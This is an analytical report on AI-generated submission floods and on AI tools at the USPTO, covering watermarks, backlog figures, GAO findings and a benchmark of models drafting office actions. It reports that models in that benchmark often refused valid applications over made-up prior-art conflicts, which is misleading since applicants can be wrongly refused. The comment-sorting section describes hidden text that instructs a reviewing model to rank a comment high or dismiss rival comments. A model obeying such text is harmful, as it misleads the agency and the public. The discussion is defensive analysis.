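A watermark would avoid guesswork by building a signal into the text. In one well-known design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the model favours one half. Ordinary text uses words from the favoured half about 50% of the time. If watermarked text does so 70% of the time, a 200-word passage contains about 140 such words instead of 100. That 40-word gap is nearly six times the variation of about seven words that chance would normally produce. In a 20-word passage, the gap is four words and chance variation is about two, so the difference is too small to identify a watermark reliably.

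A watermark could identify a machine-written patent description but not a short comment. It also works only if the company running the model adds it. Anyone can run a downloadable model without a watermark, or use one to reword watermarked text.

Content credentials, by contrast, vouch for genuine material. A camera or program attaches a signed record of when and how it made a file, and a reader can check the signature. These credentials would be of some use for trademark specimens, where image generators threaten the office's current methods. A squatter could still print a label for a dollar, stick it on somebody else's shirt and photograph it. The credential would confirm that the picture came from a camera, but the office needs to know whether anyone has bought a shirt with that label. Marketplace sales records would be better evidence, ideally sent by the marketplace itself.

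No patent office, registry or rule-making agency seems to have proposed either scheme for its filings. The closest federal effort concerns archives. According to Newsroom America, a group of federal agencies sought comments on provenance resources for collections affected by AI, in a consultation open until mid-October 2026.

### Which floods these rules would have stopped

The table applies three kinds of rule to the cases described earlier. The entries are judgements, since nobody can rerun the events.

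| Flood | Check for a human | Identity check | Declaration of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality comments, 2017 | Perhaps many of the 7.7 million from one student | Most of the 18 million fakes | No effect |
| South Coast emails, 2025 | Little effect | The forged ones, however many there were | Unclear, since AI use is disputed |
| Washington State sign-ins, 2026 | In place, according to GeekWire | Duplicates and false names | No effect |
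| IRS comments on digital assets | No effect | Little effect | More labels, same reading |
| Seller Growth and Huanyee trademarks | No effect | Firms rented or borrowed real attorneys | No effect |
| Doctored specimens, 2017 | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
| Australian provisionals, 2025 | No effect | No effect | More labels, same number of filings |
| Japanese applications, December 2025 | No effect | No effect | More labels if AI wrote them |

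Identity checks work well when one person or group poses as many people. They would have completely changed the net neutrality docket and settled the argument about how many South Coast emails were forged. A simple puzzle might even have stopped the student's 7.7 million comments, because paying for that many solutions would have cost him roughly $8,000 to $23,000.

Identity checks do little to stop floods of patent filings, because the people behind them aren't hiding. Australia's self-filers gave their own names, and Japan's patent office knows who filed in December 2025 even though the public doesn't yet. For trademarks, knowing who filed lets the office punish false statements afterward. But the office took almost three years to finish the Seller Growth case, and a squatter who sells a registration in the first year will have the money long before a case like that ends.

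## Examining submissions with AI

An identity check shows who filed something, but somebody still has to read the filing. Patent and trademark offices have started to use AI for parts of that reading. The USPTO's first tools date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and the office now plans to use AI in every part of patent examination.

### What the software does for a patent examiner

Squires (2026), the office's director, describes its AI tools in *Statement of John A. Squires*, his testimony to a House subcommittee. Since 2021, software has helped sort applications into technical classes. Examiners got a tool called More Like This Document later that year and another called Similarity Search in 2022. In July 2025 the office made the AI search tools mandatory for every patent application. A month later it added an image search for design patents, which protect the look of a product. In May 2026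 it was still looking for a custom image search tool for its examiners, according to Will (2026), in *USPTO seeking AI-driven image search tool for patent examiners*.

Similarity search typically turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two texts, the software multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose each list has only two numbers (real ones have hundreds). The application for the alarmed bicycle lock gets (0.8, 0.6), an old catalogue's padlock with a siren gets (0.6, 0.8), and a bicycle pump gets (0.8, −0.6). The lock and the padlock score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while the lock and the pump score 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The padlock therefore comes first in the examiner's results, even though the catalogue never uses the word "alarm".

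Gibberish should rank low in such results, but a fluent description of a lock that wouldn't work ranks as high as a correct one.

The search produces only a list of candidates, and the examiner still has to judge novelty and obviousness and give reasons. Squires says the office is developing tools to create and review office actions, but that it designs its systems to keep a person involved. He says AI has so far reduced the office's dependence on outside contractors and put more foreign prior art in examiners' files. He gives no figures for either gain, or for the hours saved per application.

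From October 2025 to April 2026, the office also ran a pilot that used its search to automatically list possible prior art for each participating application and sent the list to the applicant before examination. An engineer who learns early that an old catalogue shows her basic lock can drop the claim to it and keep the one with the three-second rule. This could save the examiner a round of letters.

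The American, European and Japanese patent offices agreed in October 2025 to set up a joint working group on AI. In the United States, the next step is AI agents. Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said they could shorten review to one year "because you can pick up the phone and have conversations" (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). A phone call may well settle in an hour what takes months by letter. But if he meant the whole wait, which was 27.9 months in February 2026, one year is a distant goal because of the backlog. By Little's law, an office that receives 475,000 new applications a year can have only about 475,000 pending if each is to take a year on average. In August 2026 the office had about 756,000 that no examiner had started.

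### The American backlog

The number of unexamined patent applications rose by almost 262,000 in the four years to January 2025, according to AGA (2026), a professional association for government finance staff. Filings grew by only 2% in fiscal year 2025, so machine-written applications can explain little of the backlog.

The later figures below come from Squires, a USPTO (2026) press release, Will, and GAO's November 2026 study, *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality*.

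| Date | Unexamined applications |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 576,103 |
| January 2025 | 837,928 |
| End of September 2025 | 788,229 |
| 6 April 2026 | 776,995 |
| May 2026 | Nearly 774,000 |
| August 2026 | About 756,000 |
| Target for end of September 2026 | About 688,000 |
| Later goal, with no date | Under 599,000 |

The office almost certainly missed its September target. It would have had to clear 68,000 applications in a few weeks, about twice as many as it had cleared in the previous eleven months.

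The backlog fell by about 6,200 a month from January to September 2025 and by about 2,900 a month over the next eleven months. The AI search tools were mandatory throughout the slower period but for only about the last quarter of the faster one. These figures don't show that AI either sped up or slowed down the office. Part of the difference is seasonal, since the office says it gets most done from April to September, the second half of its fiscal year.

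The average wait for a first letter grew while the backlog shrank. It was 14.8 months at the end of 2020, 20.5 months in January 2025 and 22.2 months in February 2026. Squires attributes the increase to a drive to clear the 80,000 oldest applications, about 70% of which had received a letter by March. His explanation makes sense, because the average covers the applications that get a letter in a given period, so answering a three-year-old application raises it. Dividing the August backlog by a year's filings gives about 19 months, which is a better guide to a new applicant's wait. Kappos told Congress in September 2026 that the wait for a first letter had begun to improve.

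The wait for a final decision looks worse. The office aimed to keep it under 28.1 months through September 2026, but GAO found that it grew 11% between January 2025 and August 2026, which would take it from 26.2 months to about 29.

### AI, quotas and staff

The USPTO required examiners to review more applications, cut their training and expanded AI search, all at about the same time, so the totals can't show which of these measures reduced the backlog.

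Suppose an examiner has 1,600 hours a year and spends 20 on each application, so she finishes 80. Her managers raise the quota to 88, which leaves her 18.2 hours for each. If AI search saves her two hours per application, she can examine as carefully as before. If it saves half an hour, she has to spend less time on the rest of the examination, but the office reports the same 10% increase in output.

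The office could have told these apart by making AI search mandatory in some technical groups a few months before the others. Instead, it made the tools mandatory for every application in the same month, which left no group for comparison. This fits a pattern, since an earlier GAO study, *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025), found that the office had never evaluated the outcomes of seven of its 14 pilot programmes.

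Trademarks are a partial comparison, because the office shortened that queue before it had much AI. Squires puts the average wait for a first letter on a trademark at 8.5 months at its peak in 2023, 6.1 months in December 2024 and 4.5 months in March 2026. He lists AI among the causes, but he also says the first AI project in trademark filing and examination launched in February 2026, a month before he testified. New application forms and a new fee rule contributed more. Since January 2025, the share of applications that arrive complete has risen from 66% to 83%. The office also hired examining attorneys, paid bonuses and simplified its first letters.

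The law firm Sughrue's *USPTO Update Eleven Months into the New Administration* (2025) reports that the office had planned to hire over 1,600 patent examiners in fiscal year 2025, but a federal hiring freeze and high attrition interfered. The office had 8,516 examiners in March 2025, slightly fewer than the year before. By April 2026, it said it was about halfway to its current hiring goal.

### GAO's study of 5 November 2026

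GAO concluded that the office is unlikely to reach its goal of fewer than 599,000 unexamined applications before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave, even if everyone does more work. It analysed the backlog and examiner attrition, and interviewed people who know the office, including the examiners' union and former officials. A cruder calculation gives the same answer, since clearing the remaining 157,000 at 2,900 a month would take until early 2031.

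Attrition among examiners rose from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6% in 2025, and was still 7.6% in the twelve months to August 2026. With about 8,500 examiners, that means roughly 650 departures a year instead of 250. The extra 400 would have handled about 22,000 new applications a year, at an average of 56 each. New hires make up the lost output slowly, because a junior examiner gets about twice as many hours per application as a senior one. By the same arithmetic, an AI tool would have to raise every examiner's output by about 5% just to make up for the extra departures.

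The people GAO interviewed said heavier quotas and less training could keep attrition high and lower the quality of examination. Their statements are weaker evidence than the attrition figures. The union has an interest in lighter quotas, and examiners may be leaving for other reasons, such as the pressure to stop working remotely that Sughrue describes. Attrition also didn't rise further in the year the office pushed hardest for output.

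Still, evidence from before the push supports the worry about quality. In focus groups for GAO's 2025 study, nearly 50 examiners described putting output ahead of quality, which fits what Frakes and Wasserman found about examiners with less time.

In the office's April 2026 press release, Squires promised to "both eliminate choking backlogs AND improve quality", and the office said it was beating all its targets for decisions that comply with patent law. It measures performance against those targets with its own quality reviews, which GAO's 2025 study found probably overstated how well examiners were doing.

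### How well a model plays the examiner

Office actions are the next step the USPTO wants to support with AI, and *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models write them. The study uses the full correspondence on 480 recent US patents, including 1,075 letters from examiners. Ten models wrote each letter from the current claims and the applicant's last reply, if there was one. The researchers checked whether each model reached the examiner's decision, which could be a first refusal, a final refusal, an allowance or, rarely, a request for formal corrections only.

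The table gives the percentage of matching decisions for three of the stronger models.

| What the model received | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior art | 51.4 | 50.0 | 47.6 |
| The documents cited in the real case | 50.0 | 46.4 | 49.7 |
| Some of those documents, mixed with keyword search results | 52.7 | 52.8 | 42.2 |

These scores are poor. Allowances made up 44.6% of the letters, so a program that always answered "allow" would have scored within about eight points of the best result. A rule that refused every application the first time and allowed it after that would probably have beaten all ten models, since most of these cases began with a refusal and almost all ended in an allowance.

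The first two rows are more worrying. The models did about as well without any prior art as with exactly the right documents, so they were evidently not deciding by comparing the claims with those documents.

Most of the models' mistakes were unjustified refusals. Wang and colleagues report that the models often rejected applications that the examiner had allowed, citing conflicts with the prior art that did not exist. They also missed 40.3% of the novelty objections that examiners had made. The letters still looked professional. Given the right documents, GPT-5-mini scored 7.84 out of 10 for style and 3.07 for soundness. Another language model gave these scores, but they agreed fairly well with those of three human experts (a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.73 among the experts).

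The same models were much better at writing the applicant's replies, where GPT-5-mini scored 8.71 for soundness. Replying is easier because the examiner's letter lists the points to answer. The sample also inflates the reply scores, since nearly every applicant in it eventually won. But if the gap is real, AI currently helps applicants more than it helps the examiners who have to handle their filings.

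The selection of cases also limits how well the test's results apply to floods. Of its 480 records, 479 are allowances, so it contains almost no failed applications, which are the ones an overloaded office most needs help with. The test also treats the examiner's decision as the right answer, although examiners' decisions vary with the time they have.

The models were also small or already old. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are far behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably score much higher. The result is a reason not to let cheap models write refusals unsupervised, but it is weak evidence of what the office could build now.

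### Spotting unusual filing patterns

The February 2026 trademark tool does clerical work. It adds codes for the pictures in a mark, suggests a class of goods if the applicant left it out, and lists alternative spellings, so that a search for QUICK can also find KWIK. Staff used to add this information by hand, and a new mark didn't show up properly in searches until they had. Squires says a related image tool took five minutes in tests to do what had taken over five months. Most of those five months must have been time in a queue, since classifying one picture doesn't take that long.

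To detect fraud, the office is considering one tool that would monitor accounts for unusual behaviour and another that would estimate the risk that a new filing is part of a large scam. Both would analyse patterns across filings.

A filing firm might spread 160 trademark applications a day over 20 rented attorneys' names. Eight a day from one account looks normal. But if the accounts take turns, with one filing every three minutes from morning to evening, software that compares the accounts can identify them as a single operation.

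Some unusual accounts will be honest, such as that of a law firm whose client launches 100 products on the same day, so it would be wrong to refuse an application because of a flag. A flag could instead prompt the examiner to ask for proof of sales, which a company with real goods can provide in an afternoon. The examiners' manual now allows such requests only in limited circumstances.

The office already acts on clear cases. By March 2026 it had shut down 970 accounts and refused filing dates to nearly 8,000 trademark applications with unambiguous evidence of fraud.

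Patents have a similar problem. In 2025 the office created a Patent Fraud Mitigation Unit, which investigates false signatures and false claims to discounts. It also deals with people who file large numbers of patent applications without paying fees or intending to pursue them. Squires calls processing these applications a significant waste of resources. He doesn't say how many there are or whether AI wrote them. Raising fees to deter bulk filing wouldn't deter these filers, because they don't pay the fees.

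### Sorting public comments

The USPTO also has to read comments on its own rules. Squires reported 2,853 unique comments on a proposal to limit challenges to granted patents. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take about 713 hours, which a large office can manage. An agency with 40,000 differently worded comments has a much stronger reason to use AI.

Software that finds duplicates, like the IRS's, only groups letters with shared wording. A language model can also sort letters by objection, summarize each group, pick out comments with new points, and draft the agency's answers. People then have to decide which objections are significant and whether the rule should change.

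The law does not rule out examining submissions with AI. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about stockyard fees, the Supreme Court said that subordinates may sift and analyse the evidence, but that "the one who decides must hear". Whether software can count as a subordinate is less clear, but the answer may rarely matter in practice, because when the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that judges should not question an official about how he had reached his decision. Challengers therefore mostly have to rely on the written record.

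That record has to meet the standard in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which requires an agency to examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency that used AI to sort comments could lose in court if the model put an engineer's calculation in a pile labelled "general opposition" and the final rule never answered it, but it wouldn't lose just for using AI.

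Checking a sample of the comments a model sets aside won't rule out that it missed a significant one. Suppose a model sorts 20,000 comments and passes 1,000 to staff for close reading. Staff then read a random 600 of the other 19,000 and find nothing significant. They can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.5% of the 19,000, or 95 comments, are significant. If the model had missed just two, staff would have to read about 14,750 of these to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

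The people who wrote the comments can check with much less effort. An agency could publish the group it put each comment in, along with that group's summary, and give commenters two weeks to object. The engineer would see that her calculation had been left out. People who comment through a campaign might also object in bulk, but the agency can quickly verify an objection that points to a specific missing argument.

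Using a language model to review comments also creates a weakness that duplicate detection doesn't have. Someone can hide a sentence in a comment telling the model to rate that comment as important, or to describe the other side's comments as spam. An agency has to strip out such text or test its system against it, and a campaign with money at stake will keep trying new versions.

### Writing for the search tool

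Patent applicants can adapt to the tools too. JD Supra's *2025 USPTO Recap* advises that applicants who see search results before examination can tailor their filings to the results with early amendments or sworn statements. The pilot is meant to allow this, and honest applicants who do it save examiners time.

A bulk filer could use a commercial AI search tool to pick out unpatentable claims that the patent office's own AI search would fail to catch. Suppose the office's search misses the decisive document for one in ten unpatentable claims. If filers submit claims without testing them, an examiner who relies on the search wrongly grants 10% of the unpatentable ones. But a filer could generate 1,000 unpatentable variations on a lock, run them all through a similar commercial tool and file only the 100 for which nothing turns up. If both tools miss the same documents, the office's search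 fails on all 100, even though its error rate on untested claims is still 10%.

An office can defend itself by making its search hard to imitate, for example by having examiners run a second search with a different method. The second search uses up some of the time that the first tool saved.

### Checking the tool's answers

An examiner can check some AI results much faster than others. If the software flags an old catalogue as showing all four parts of a lock in a patent application, she can check the catalogue in a few minutes. If it finds no document that shows the lock, she can confirm that only by searching again. So a tired examiner who trusts the tool will make most of her uncorrected mistakes by granting patents she should have refused.

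Applicants correct many of the other mistakes because they receive the refusals, but competitors get no letter when the office wrongly grants a patent. An inventor refused over an imaginary conflict with an earlier document can reply that the document doesn't say that. A professional will do so, which takes another round of letters. A first-time inventor without an attorney may believe a fluent letter and give up, and the office would record the abandoned application as a successful refusal.

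In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers with longer queues rationally check fewer AI drafts. Checking would therefore decline first at an office with 756,000 waiting applications and rising quotas.

The office could measure this by randomly assigning applications to examiners with and without a given tool, then having a second examiner, who doesn't know which group a case came from, search each one from scratch. To detect a rise in wrongful grants from 10% to 15%, it would need about 680 applications in each group. At 20 hours each, the second searches would take about 27,000 hours, which is a year's work for 17 examiners, or only 0.2% of its staff. The second examiners would make mistakes too, so the measured rates would be rough, but the comparison between the groups would still be fair.

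### Whether AI can keep up with AI

Despite these risks, the best argument for examining with AI is that nothing else an office controls can grow as fast as machine-written submissions. Hiring is slow, and GAO's figures show how easily departures cancel it out. Naito objects that AI gives reviewers only a one-time gain.

Both sides are right, because the gain in capacity depends on how much human time each application still needs. Suppose an office is at capacity with 20 hours of human work per application. If AI does all the searching and leaves 12 hours, capacity rises by two-thirds. If it leaves only two hours, capacity rises tenfold. The table shows how many years of growth in filings each increase would cover.

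| Human hours left per application | 2% growth a year | 10% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 26 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 116 | 24 | 8.8 |

If filings grow 2% a year, as American filings did in 2025, even the modest tool would be enough for a generation, and Naito's objection hardly matters. At 30% growth, the tool would be enough for less than two years, and the office would have to keep cutting human time every year.

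In two hours, an examiner can read a set of claims and check a refusal against the documents it cites, but can't repeat a search that found nothing. An office that cut examination time that far would in effect be relying on the software's search when it granted patents, even though an examiner signed them. That might still be acceptable if the best current models search better than a hurried person does, which is quite possible. The office would then do better to use some of the saved hours to examine a random sample of grants in full a second time, and to publish the error rate alongside the backlog.
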